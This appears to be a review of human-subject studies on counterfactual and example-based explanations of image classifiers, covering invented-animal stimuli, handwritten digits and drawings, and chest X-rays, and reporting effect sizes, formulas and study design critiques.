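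Another advantage of invented animals such as Peekies is that no participant has prior knowledge of them. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), a paper on an earlier version of the image generator, explains this advantage with a study that used photographs. Some participants in that study began reasoning about specific horse-riding equipment, so they evidently knew more about the subject than others did.

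The generator can also redraw a picture with only one attribute changed, which is how Sixt and colleagues measured what mattered to the classifier.

| Attribute changed | Linked to the animal? | Predictions that flipped | Change in score explained by the attribute ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | yes | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | yes | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | yes | 3.9% | 0.307 |
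| Bending (part of posture) | no | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | no | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The last column shows how well a straight line predicts the change in the classifier's score from the change in the attribute. Changing the background sometimes flips the prediction, but a redder background doesn't consistently move the score towards either animal. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

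This answer key is reasonable, but it depends on what "relevant" means. Bending an animal flips the prediction almost as often as changing its block shape. Someone who calls an attribute relevant if it can ever change the prediction could fairly object to being marked wrong.

### Stepping along the weight vector

To make counterfactual examples, Sixt and colleagues used an invertible neural network, which can run backwards as well as forwards. Forwards, it turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$. A simple classifier then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

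$$f(x) = w^T z + b$$

The sign of this score decides between Peeky and Stretchy. To change the score, the program adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the weight vector $w$ to the features, then runs the network backwards to get a new image:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

Adding $\alpha w$ to the features $z$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w^T w$. In an invented example with two features, let $w = (2, 1)$, $b = 0$ and $z = (1, -4)$. The score is 2 − 4 = −2, and we can call this class Peeky. Since $w^T w$ is 5, a step with $\alpha = 0.8$ raises the score by 4, to 2. The new features are (2.6, −3.2), which the network turns into a picture that it classifies as a Stretchy.

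These pictures are also nearest counterfactuals, with distance measured between features instead of pixels, because no shorter step in feature space would reach the same score. They avoid the invisible changes of an adversarial example because the network is also trained to produce realistic images when it runs backwards. The legs visibly move and the colour changes, but the calculation does not require the background to stay the same.

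Participants saw 50 of these pictures in ten rows of five. Each row showed one animal changing from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with "unsure" in the middle.

### A grid of ordinary pictures

The comparison group also saw 50 pictures in five columns, running from very certain Peeky to very certain Stretchy, but these were ordinary pictures from the dataset. Each column covered a fifth of the range of scores. A viewer can look down a column to see what its animals share and across the columns to see what changes.

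This grid is easy to make for any classifier that outputs a score, because it needs no generator, and people can learn quite a lot from it. In Schuessler and colleagues' first test of the idea, 30 people studied a larger grid of 150 pictures. Of these, 83% correctly said that the position of the limbs was relevant, but only 43% recognised that colour mattered. Sixt and colleagues repeated this check with their own 50-picture grid. Of 43 people, 86% got the legs right and 49% got colour right, which left plenty of room for a better explanation.

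A third group saw "concepts", patterns that a program had found inside the network. For each concept, participants saw example pictures with the matching region highlighted.

### Who found the biases

For the main experiment, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned 80 to each explanation. Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier, gave a written reason, and earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. Sixt and colleagues had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that counterfactuals would beat the grid and the grid would beat concepts.

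They removed 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Background | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Block shape | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
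| Posture | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Overall, people with counterfactuals scored 3.7 percentage points higher than people with the grid, which is less than a fifth of a question out of five questions. The difference was not significant (p = .441).

Even this small lead might come from the exclusions. Sixt and colleagues removed 18 people from the counterfactual group but only 9 from the grid group. If everyone they removed had guessed at random, including them would have made the averages 76.7% for counterfactuals and 77.3% for the grid.

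The concepts did much worse than guessing. People expected the highlighting to isolate a relevant attribute, but it often covered the whole animal, where legs, colour and shape overlap. One participant expected it to mark "only the portion of the image that contains the legs and spine". Any method that explains by highlighting a region has this problem with colour and shape, because they occupy the same place.

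### Why the two displays had opposite strengths

The groups had similar totals but differed greatly on individual attributes. Everyone who saw counterfactuals recognised that the legs mattered. They were also much better than the grid group at noticing colour, but worse on the background. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, but all three remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p < .001 for legs, and p = .033 for both colour and background).

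Colour is hard to spot in the grid because it is only loosely linked to whether an animal is Peeky or Stretchy. One person who saw the grid rejected colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". Most people who expected every picture to fit the rule missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they had. The pattern is easier to see in a counterfactual row, where the animal stays nearly the same while its colour gradually changes. One person who saw these rows wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue", and added that this wasn't always true.

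The variety in the grid probably helped people judge the role of the background. Red and blue backgrounds appear in every column, so people can see that the classifier gives similar scores to animals on very different backgrounds. A counterfactual row hardly changes the background, so it can't show the effect of a large change, and any small shift stands out.

Which display is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Among people who saw counterfactuals, 18% missed colour and 21% wrongly suspected the background, compared with 41% and 4% of those who saw the grid. Someone checking a classifier for bias might accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed biases, because they can test an attribute they suspect but have no reason to test one they don't.

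### The background that barely moved

The people who suspected the background had noticed a real change in the pictures. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to read the attributes from a picture and used it to measure how much each attribute changed across a row of counterfactuals. On average, the position of the legs changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624 and colour by 0.440. The background changed by 0.045, about 5% of its possible range.

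In their written reasons, 29 people said they saw no change in the background and concluded that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change, but nine of them thought it was too slight to matter. The other 12 decided that the background was relevant, and one pointed out that it "changes in every case", even if only a little.

Only 13 of the 62 people in this group got the background wrong, and 12 of those 13 had noticed the shift. Almost everyone who didn't notice it was right, while those who did were wrong more than half the time. If the shift had been too small to see, they would have had nothing to misinterpret.

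Their reasoning was sensible, because they had learned that the pictures showed what the classifier responds to, and the background was changing along with the score. Telling people to ignore faint changes would have helped here, but it would be bad advice for a classifier that relies on a faint cue. A better check is to change only the background and show people what happens to the score.

However, a side effect doesn't always mislead people. The animals also tilted slightly along the rows, by 0.186 on a scale about one unit wide, a larger share of the range than the background's shift. Yet people judged posture equally well with counterfactuals and with the grid. Perhaps a small tilt is harder to notice than a change in background colour, or perhaps posture was confusing enough in both displays that the tilt made no difference.

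### Unwanted changes in other generators

Sixt and colleagues conclude that counterfactual generators should alter only the relevant attributes. Generators for realistic images can also alter irrelevant ones, as when DIFFusion changed the scenery behind a grass. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an earlier method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it changed "young" faces to "old", because older men in the data were more likely to have beards.

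A viewer can't tell from such a picture why the patch appeared. The age classifier may use a dark chin as a sign of age, which would be a flaw. Or the generator may have added the patch only because beards and age go together in its training data, in which case it reveals nothing about the classifier. Editing only the chin and checking whether the classifier's score changes would help to show which explanation is right.

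Newer generators still have this problem. Many diffusion models use a technique called guidance to strengthen a requested change, but this can strengthen other changes too. In one test in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), standard guidance was meant to change only the medical finding in a chest X-ray, but it also shifted signs of the patient's race and sex. Guiding attributes separately reduced these shifts while changing the finding at least as well. This improved the pictures, but the test didn't involve people interpreting them.

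A realistic change without obvious side effects can still mislead if it exploits a quirk in how the classifier treats one particular picture. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues that most existing methods don't guard against this, and repeats an older principle that a misleading explanation is worse than none. Sixt and colleagues found that people judged the background more accurately from ordinary pictures than from counterfactuals, which fits that principle.

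### Showing what doesn't matter

One remedy is to show people the irrelevant attributes. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) generated "alterfactual" pictures, which change the input as much as possible while keeping it the same distance from the classifier's boundary. For a classifier that separates ankle boots from sneakers, an alterfactual might change a boot's colour or the width of its shaft, while a counterfactual might remove the shaft.

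In one study, 131 people in four groups saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both, or only the original pictures. They predicted the classifier's answers for eight shoes, half of which it had got wrong. People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, did better than those who saw only the originals or only counterfactuals.

Counterfactuals alone were not significantly better than the original pictures. The effect sizes that Mertes and colleagues report imply an advantage of about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 for alterfactuals and 0.97 for both together. Unlike Sixt and colleagues' grid group, the control group had no scores to compare, so it was a weaker baseline. The generated pictures also depended on the classifier's answer for each shoe. If a counterfactual adds a shaft, for instance, the classifier must have called the original a sneaker. Some of the benefit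 may therefore come from clues to the answer for that one shoe.

When Mertes and colleagues asked which features the classifier used, the four groups did about equally well. People who had seen no explanation were already good at this, probably because they knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. The researchers also had to use other explanation methods to infer the right answers, and they warn that their choice of features may not be completely accurate. Invented animals avoid both problems. Nobody appears to have tried alterfactuals on Peeky and Stretchy, though, where they might prevent the error about the background.

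### A sorted list that lost

In a different task, a plain sorted list did worse than an interface that could suggest counterfactuals. In *VLSlice*, Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023) studied a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They asked 22 people with training or experience in AI to look for groups of pictures that the model treated similarly, such as people it scored as more or less like a "CEO". One interface listed pictures by how much better they fitted "CEO" than "person". The other grouped similar pictures and could suggest counterfactual groups, which looked similar but moved the score the other way.

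People with the second interface collected about 85 more pictures per task, and their sets were more coherent. The counterfactual groups seem to have helped them notice when a set was too narrow. Many people with the sorted list labelled a set "formal wear" although it contained only men in suits. One person with the second interface made a similar set, but realised from the counterfactuals that he had found "men in suits" and then searched for women's formal clothes.

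This doesn't overturn Sixt and colleagues' result. The second interface also offered searching, filtering and a graph, so its advantage can't be attributed to the counterfactual groups alone, and Slyman and colleagues had no ground truth for what the model relied on. Their study does reveal a weakness of sorted displays that the invented animals could hardly expose, because Sixt and colleagues gave participants five attributes to judge, whereas Slyman and colleagues' participants had to think of the attributes themselves. People who used the sorted display still rated their sets as fairly coherent, at 5.09 out of 7 on average.

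Martin Schuessler, who led the invented-animal study jointly with Leon Sixt, still recommends simple examples as the baseline for judging new explanations. His doctoral dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, concludes that simple examples can be just as effective overall as more sophisticated explanations and are easier to produce, although counterfactuals help people discover biases. The dissertation includes the invented-animal study and draws on it for this conclusion, so it isn't independent support. Sixt and colleagues published their pictures, videos and questionnaire, and estimated that testing one new explanation against the grid of examples would cost about £1,400.

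## Drawings and digits that the classifier got wrong

People who studied Peeky and Stretchy had to work out what a classifier relied on in general. Someone who draws an avocado and sees a program guess "pear" wants to know why it didn't guess "avocado" for that one drawing. The foil here is the right answer, which she already knows. A typical avocado would show her what the program does recognise, and a pear that resembles her drawing would show her what the program confused it with.

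### Avocados, pears and potatoes

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) compared the effects of two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program guesses what people are drawing. Some users saw other people's drawings of the object they had meant to draw, some saw the most similar drawings of different objects, such as a pear or a potato for an avocado, and some saw both. All the examples came from the program's training data. Users then rated how well they understood the program and how capable they thought it was.

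After the program failed, users who saw drawings of the intended object felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Drawings of other objects, which Jin and colleagues classify as counterfactual examples, did not reliably have either effect. When the program had guessed correctly, the examples did not affect the ratings, perhaps because people had no questions about the result.

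Cai and colleagues think the drawings of other objects sometimes exposed the program's limitations and may have surprised people. If someone draws a careful avocado and the program shows her a potato, for instance, she learns mainly that it can't tell the two apart.

An explanation that lowers someone's opinion of the program may still have worked. The program had just got the drawing wrong, so someone who thinks less of it afterwards may understand it better. A user who looks at good drawings of avocados might instead blame her own drawing and rate the program more highly than it deserves. In the pension study, empty explanations satisfied people about as much as useful ones did, so the higher ratings on QuickDraw don't show that anyone learned more.

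Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, suggest another reason for the disappointing result. A user could see drawings from three different classes at once, and a pear, a potato and a third object each differ from an avocado in a different way. This variety can't fully explain the result, because people who judged bird labels did better with one photograph from each of five species than with five photographs of one species. But they needed to see alternatives to decide whether a label was right, whereas a QuickDraw user already knew what she had drawn.

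Cai and colleagues asked users for their opinions but did not test their understanding. They could have asked users to draw the avocado again, which would suit a game. But that test would favour the typical drawings, because a user could copy one and succeed without knowing what was wrong with her first attempt. It would be harder to succeed without understanding if users had to predict how the program would label someone else's drawing.

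### Examples that excuse an error

Similar examples can also make a classifier's mistakes seem less wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people on a classifier of handwritten digits that explains its decisions with similar cases from its data. People who saw these cases considered the classifier's errors more correct than people who didn't.

If a program labels a messy 5 as a 3, then shows 3s that other people wrote in much the same way, the label starts to look defensible. Sometimes it is, since some handwriting is ambiguous. But when people judged whether birds had been labeled correctly, seeing photographs of the predicted species also led them to accept more wrong labels.

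These digits made people somewhat more sympathetic to the classifier, but the pears and potatoes on QuickDraw did not reliably do so, possibly because QuickDraw users had made the drawings themselves. Someone who has just drawn an avocado knows it isn't a potato, whereas a stranger's digit might really be a 3. Neither study tested this explanation.

People's sympathy for the classifier also has limits. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, once the classifier's error rate rose above about 4%, people trusted it less and considered it less reasonable and less correct.

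### How few methods people have tried

Cai and colleagues had a large sample for this field, where most methods for generating counterfactuals have no user study. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. They found 25 papers that tested their own method on users, and only seven that compared it with another method in a user study. Of all 117 papers in the survey, 36 included some kind of user study, and that share was falling as the field grew.

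Delaney and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that survey, write that about 7% of methods "have actually been tested on users", but in the survey the 7% covers only comparisons between methods. The looser figure of 25 is hardly reassuring, because Keane and colleagues judge many of the studies flawed, with too few participants or unsuitable statistics. They compare the technical refinements in this literature to "elaborate bells and whistles that no human-ear can hear". People can barely hear the changes in Kelly and Chockler's altered music clips.

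Keane and colleagues particularly doubt that closeness makes a counterfactual plausible. A house with 2.312 rooms makes no sense, even though it is very close to one with two rooms. They knew of no user study that had established which distance measure matches people's sense of how close two examples are.

### Asking people to make the counterfactual

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals instead of showing them an algorithm's. One of the study's two classifiers recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images, with 98.93% accuracy. The other sorted QuickDraw drawings into bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, with 97.02% accuracy. The researchers randomly picked 50 of the 107 digits and 30 of the 447 drawings that the classifiers had got wrong.

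The participants were computer science students at University College Dublin. Forty-two edited the digits and five edited the drawings, as a pilot. Each student saw one image at a time, with the program's label and the correct one. For example, if the program had labelled a 5 as a 3, the student was asked to change the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Students could add to the image with a pen, erase parts of it, or start again.

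Half of the students who edited digits got a different instruction, to make "the smallest possible changes needed". A search for the nearest counterfactual does the same, so comparing the two groups tests whether people can act like the algorithm when asked.

The students produced 2,250 edited images. Delaney and colleagues averaged the edits to each image and compared the result with the output of four algorithms. Min-Edit is the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. CEM and VLK add conditions meant to make the counterfactual more realistic, and Revise searches using a model trained to generate images.

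They measured the size of an edit in two ways. If $I_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original and $I'_i$ is its brightness after the edit, the distances are

$$L_1 = \sum_i |I_i - I'_i| \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - I'_i)^2}$$

The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and black and white differ by 1. Suppose a student draws a rotor blade by turning 50 white pixels black. Her edit has an $L_1$ distance of 50 and an $L_2$ distance of about 7.1. If an algorithm instead shifts every pixel by 0.03, its edit has an $L_1$ distance of about 23.5 and an $L_2$ distance of 0.84. The algorithm's image is closer to the original by both measures, although most people would notice only the rotor blade.

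### Larger and more meaningful changes

The students changed the digits much more than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK did, by both $L_1$ and $L_2$, but Revise's changes were larger than the students' by $L_1$ and about the same size by $L_2$. The five students who edited drawings also made larger changes than the algorithms.

Students who had to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the other group, but larger ones than the algorithms that search for small changes. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people don't edit minimally even when they try to.

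The editing tool could account for part of this. A student with a pen and an eraser can't shift 784 pixels by 3%. As Delaney and colleagues describe it, the tool also didn't tell students when the program would accept the new image. The algorithm can stop just past the point where the label changes, but a student had to guess where that point was and would sensibly make a slightly larger edit to be safe. The experiment shows that people don't make the algorithm's edits, but not how small an edit they would choose if they had the algorithm's information and tools.

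Averaging the students' edits can't explain why they were larger. The average of several edited images is never farther from the original than those images are on average, so if anything the students changed the images more than the measurements show.

Students and algorithms also made different kinds of edits. When the program mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, students added rotor blades. Three of the algorithms changed a few pixels imperceptibly, and Revise found no counterfactual. The program also mistook an unfinished pizza for a mushroom, and students finished the drawing. The person who drew it had only 20 seconds and evidently ran out of time. In both experiments, students added pixels more often than they erased them. Delaney and colleagues link this to an earlier finding by the psychologist Ruth Byrne that people imagining how things could have been different tend to add something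 rather than take something away.

### How typical the edits were

The table shows two of the automatic measures that Delaney and colleagues used to check whether the edited images were good members of the correct class. Confidence is the classifier's average confidence in the correct label when random parts of the network are switched off. The stand-in score is how well a simple classifier trained only on the edited images recognised real ones.

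| Who made the edit | Confidence, digits | Confidence, drawings | Stand-in score, digits | Stand-in score, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.72 | 41.29 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.17 | 41.46 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.25 | 45.85 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.76 | 49.42 |
| Students | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.05 | 55.98 |

The gap in confidence is large, but the difference in distance partly explains it. An algorithm that stops as soon as the label changes will produce images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Students made larger changes, so the classifier labeled their images with higher confidence.

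The stand-in scores are less impressive for digits. A score of 100 would mean that the edited digits were as useful as 50 well-chosen real ones, which let the simple classifier recognise 75.57% of test digits. The students' score of 50.05 corresponds to about 37.8% of digits, and VLK's score of 49.25 to about 37.2%. The students lead more clearly on drawings, but only five students took part.

Two of the algorithms, Revise and VLK, produced more realistic images than the students did by another measure, which compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the real data. On digits, Revise scored 0.32 and VLK 0.08, against 0.06 for the students. Both algorithms also scored better than the students on drawings.

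The best evidence that students aimed for a typical member of the class comes from a comparison with prototypes, real images that an algorithm picks out as representative. Delaney and colleagues measured how alike an edited image $A$ and a prototype $B$ are to the classifier:

$$k(A, B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A \rVert \, \lVert g_B \rVert}$$

Here $g_A$ lists how each of the network's weights would need to change for it to do better on $A$, and $g_B$ does the same for $B$. The result is 1 if the two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. By this measure, the students' edits were closer to prototypes of the correct class than any algorithm's were, for both digits and drawings.

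Averaging could have helped the students, because it smooths out individual habits such as writing a 5 with a long or short top stroke. Each student's own edit may have been less typical than the average. The added rotor blades still suggest that the tendency is real, since a rotor is the obvious thing to add to make a drawing look like a helicopter.

### What people make and what teaches them

Delaney and colleagues treat the students' edits as a "ground truth" for judging algorithms, but people may not produce the explanations that would teach them most. The edits show what students would change in an image. The experiment didn't test whether studying those edits helps anyone predict the classifier's output. In a feeding game that did test learning, people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones.

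The students also knew nothing about the classifier except its wrong answer. Suppose two classifiers both label the same 5 as a 3, one because it ignores the top stroke and the other because of a speck in the corner. A student would probably fix the 5 the same way for both. Her edit could show someone what a clear 5 looks like, but not which classifier has which fault. An algorithm's edits could differ between the two classifiers, because it searches each one separately, but those edits would help people only if they were visible.

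Delaney and colleagues propose explaining the difference between people and algorithms in terms of "explanation goals". Their instructions do seem to have given the students a different goal, because they asked students to help the program get the label right. Someone who wants to help a pupil recognise a 5 writes a clear one, whereas a search for the nearest counterfactual returns roughly the worst shape that still counts as a 5. If students had been asked to show another person why the program had answered "3", they might have made smaller edits, or added a confusing speck instead of a clearer stroke.

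That answer explains why the edits differ, but not which kind is more useful. Keane and colleagues describe experiments at the University of Ulm in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features well above those that changed only one. This is another reason to doubt that people want the smallest change, but the Ulm experiments also collected ratings, and people's preferences don't settle which kind is more useful.

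### Showing the goal or the boundary

People learn different things from a typical example and a close one. Imagine a scale on which a typical mushroom is at 0, a typical helicopter is at 10, and the classifier switches from "mushroom" to "helicopter" at 5. A poor drawing of a helicopter is at 4, so the classifier labels it a mushroom. The nearest counterfactual is just past 5.

A QuickDraw user who sees a helicopter at 10 learns what to aim for, which is probably what she wants, since she would like the program to recognise her next attempt. But somebody else's helicopter may also have a longer tail or face the other way, and she can't tell which differences mattered. She also can't tell that her drawing was nearly good enough.

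When a classifier labels a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, the nearest counterfactual is a slightly altered version that it labels as a helicopter. This would show the person who drew it what changes the label, if she could see the difference. It would be more useful to someone who wants to know how easily the label changes, or who suspects that the classifier is responding to a speck. It is a poor model for someone who wants to draw a better helicopter, because a slightly worse version would be labeled a mushroom again.

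The students' edits fall somewhere in between, perhaps at 8. They keep the original drawing and add the missing part, so a viewer can see what to change without having to match her drawing to a stranger's. A helicopter without its rotor is a near miss in Winston's sense. But like any exaggerated counterfactual, the edit shows a change that is sufficient without showing how much of it was necessary, and half a rotor might have been enough.

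This compromise matters less for tables of numbers, where the smallest change is often easy to read. Delaney's doctoral thesis, *Post-Hoc, Contrastive, Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Time Series and Image Data* (2024), concludes that the properties of good explanations don't easily carry over from tables to images or to signals recorded over time.

Keane and colleagues compare two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. One was a real recording from the other class, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other was a synthetic recording from Wachter and colleagues' search, at a distance of only 3.88, but it contained a spike that made it unlike the real data. Keane and colleagues doubt that people would find either one plausible.

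In *V-CECE* (2025), Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues try to keep the changes meaningful by editing whole objects in a photograph, while still looking for the boundary. For a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move, their program finds a real street scene from the other class with similar contents. It then works out the smallest total change that would turn the original photograph's list of objects into that scene's list by adding, removing and swapping objects. Swapping related objects counts as a smaller change than swapping unrelated ones, based on a network of word meanings. An image generator then makes the edits one at a time until the classifier's answer changes.

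Volunteers look through the resulting sequence of pictures and mark the step at which they think the label should change. If the classifier changes its answer at a different step, it may not be using the objects in the scene as a person would. This procedure lets researchers compare the classifier's boundary directly with a person's, whereas Delaney and colleagues' students could only guess where the classifier's boundary was.

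The edits changed the answers of two convolutional networks, an older type of classifier, in only 84.8% and 88.9% of cases. Spanos and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks don't reason about street scenes as people do. That may be right, but the pictures also became much less realistic as the edits accumulated, so a classifier could have missed an added object because the generator drew it badly.

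## Chest X-rays: altered images for lay people and clinicians

Few people can tell whether an edited chest X-ray still shows pneumonia, though most can tell whether a car should stop in an edited street scene. A patient who compares her X-ray with an altered version may see that one lung has become whiter but not know whether that is worse. A radiologist can judge the change, but she already has firm ideas about which features a classifier should use and may assume that it uses them.

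### Two generators that undo each other's work

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made altered X-rays for people without medical training. Their classifier sorts X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia" and got 91.7% of test images right. They chose not to try to improve it, because people need to understand a classifier's mistakes as well as its successes.

They altered the X-rays with an adapted version of CycleGAN, which trains two image generators together. Generator $G$ turns a normal X-ray into one with pneumonia, and generator $F$ does the reverse. Datasets rarely contain matched X-rays that differ only in the disease, so the generators learn from two unmatched collections. As with the voice generator that Zhang and Lim tried, $G$'s output should pass as real, and converting it back with $F$ should recover the original. $G$ should also leave an X-ray unchanged if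 it already shows pneumonia. The same conditions apply to $F$ in reverse.

None of these conditions involves the classifier. An ordinary CycleGAN learns how the two collections differ, including differences that the classifier ignores. Mertes and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the classifier's output:

$$\lVert C(G(x)) - (0, 1) \rVert^2 + \lVert C(F(y)) - (1, 0) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a normal X-ray, $y$ is a pneumonia X-ray, and $C$ gives the classifier's probabilities for "normal" and "pneumonia", in that order. Suppose an altered version of $x$ gets probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The classifier already labels it pneumonia, but the penalty is still 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. At 0.05 and 0.95 the penalty would be only 0.005, so training favours changes that go well past the boundary.

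With the penalty, 94.68% of the altered test images changed the classifier's output, compared with 37.75% for an ordinary CycleGAN. The penalized version succeeded for 99.77% of images when adding pneumonia and 87.19% when removing it.

Mertes and colleagues wanted strong changes because lay people don't know the fine details of an X-ray. They warn that experts might find the same changes exaggerated, and suggest aiming for probabilities such as 0.49 and 0.51 to get subtler changes. They did not test this thoroughly.

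With the extra penalty, the generators are still trained to imitate real pneumonia X-rays, so they may add a typical sign of pneumonia that the classifier doesn't use, much as another generator added dark chins to older faces.

### What lay people understood

The user study compared these counterfactuals with two kinds of saliency map. LIME approximates the classifier with a simpler model and highlights the five patches of the image that mattered most. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through the network and colours individual pixels by their importance.

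Mertes and colleagues analysed data from 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each person saw one type of explanation for 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Moving a slider gradually turned the original X-ray into the counterfactual, or faded in the saliency map. In a pilot study, people had often assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did, so participants in the main study gave their own diagnosis before predicting the classifier's, and then learned the classifier's actual diagnosis.

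The table shows the advantage of the counterfactuals over each saliency map in standard deviations.

| Measure | Over LRP | Over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier relies on | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

People who saw counterfactuals were also more confident in their correct predictions, but not in their incorrect ones. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, even though they predicted its answers much less accurately. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust was unjustified.

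The counterfactuals' large advantage in prediction probably overstates how much people understood, because the images contained clues to the answer, as they did for boots and sneakers. If the lungs became cloudier as the slider moved, people could infer that the classifier had labeled the original normal. The saliency maps didn't contain this kind of clue.

The written descriptions are better evidence. After the 12 predictions, participants explained what they thought the classifier looked for, and got credit for mentioning cloudy or white areas in the lungs. This was a fair test, because the classifier was trained on X-rays labelled "lung opacity", which Mertes and colleagues renamed "pneumonia" for simplicity. Some people who had seen saliency maps named the abdomen, the spine or the armpits instead. Cloudy areas appear where a healthy lung would be clear, so viewers can't tell from the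 highlighting which of the two the classifier detected.

The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't rule out that the saliency maps made people worse at the task, as the highlighted concepts seem to have done for Peeky and Stretchy. A group that saw X-rays sorted by the classifier's output would have been a tougher comparison. Cloudiness is also easy to show by altering a picture, and Mertes and colleagues expect the altered images' advantage to depend partly on that.

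### A picture of the same patient, healthy

A counterfactual X-ray is altered to change a classifier's output, and if the classifier is wrong, the alteration may remove something harmless. A person who sees her own X-ray beside a version with clear lungs could easily think the second picture shows how she would look if she recovered. She might then conclude that whatever disappeared was the disease.

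*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a classifier that sometimes mistook a port for a mass. A port is a small device that doctors implant under the skin to give drugs. The counterfactual shrank the port, which made the mistake obvious to a radiologist. A patient who didn't recognise the port would see a suspicious white spot shrink, and might think this confirmed that she had a tumour.

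A realistically edited image can still appear to show the disease, even to a doctor. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which physicians read medical images after a program had erased the finding and filled in the gap. The physicians could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, yet they still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of images where it had been erased.

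The erasing worked well for small growths in colonoscopy images. Physicians reported a finding in the edited images about as often as in images of healthy tissue. Most of the findings they still reported after the erasing were in other kinds of image. This may be because a disease leaves signs elsewhere, such as swelling or displaced tissue, which the program didn't erase. Physicians may also have reported findings that were never there, as they sometimes did for healthy tissue. Even if such an edit stops a classifier from detecting a disease, the edited image may not convincingly show a healthy patient.

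Other recent studies have asked clinicians to judge altered images. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, altered images of the retina. Specialists couldn't distinguish the altered colour photographs from real ones, but they did better than chance at spotting altered cross-sectional scans. They graded the disease in altered images about as well as in real ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists rated the realism of mammograms altered to look healthy. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists judged whether changes to chest X-rays were clinically relevant. These are useful checks on plausibility, but a doctor who finds an image realistic may still not make a better decision after seeing it.

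### Radiologists and the nearly unchanged X-ray

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, asked 12 trainee radiologists whether they understood a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. Each trainee diagnosed six X-rays, saw the classifier's decision for each, and then rated four conditions: the decision alone, a saliency map, a pair of images from an ordinary CycleGAN, and a video made with Singla and colleagues' method. The video showed the X-ray changing gradually as the classifier's output moved from negative to positive.

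On a five-point scale, the trainees rated their understanding at 3.14 with the decision alone, 3.24 with CycleGAN, 3.31 with the saliency map and 3.72 with the video. Only the difference between the video and the decision alone was significant. The trainees always saw the decision alone first, so some of the improvement could come from spending longer with the case. Singla and colleagues also analysed the 72 ratings in each condition as though they came from 72 people, which makes the p-value hard to interpret.

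CycleGAN images scored higher for realism (4.55 against 4.24) and for looking like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14), but trainees often couldn't see what had changed. One wrote that the difference was "within the spectrum of a repeat chest x-ray". Trainees also agreed less that the changes were related to an enlarged heart (2.83 against 3.46). About half of the CycleGAN images did not change the classifier's output, so many of these near-identical images were not counterfactuals.

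Trainees' expertise helped them interpret the explanations. Some objected that the saliency map covered the heart but not its border, which they needed to compare the heart's width with the chest's. Others noticed that the videos changed the density of the image, which shouldn't affect this diagnosis. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been using such changes as a shortcut, though the generator could also have introduced them.

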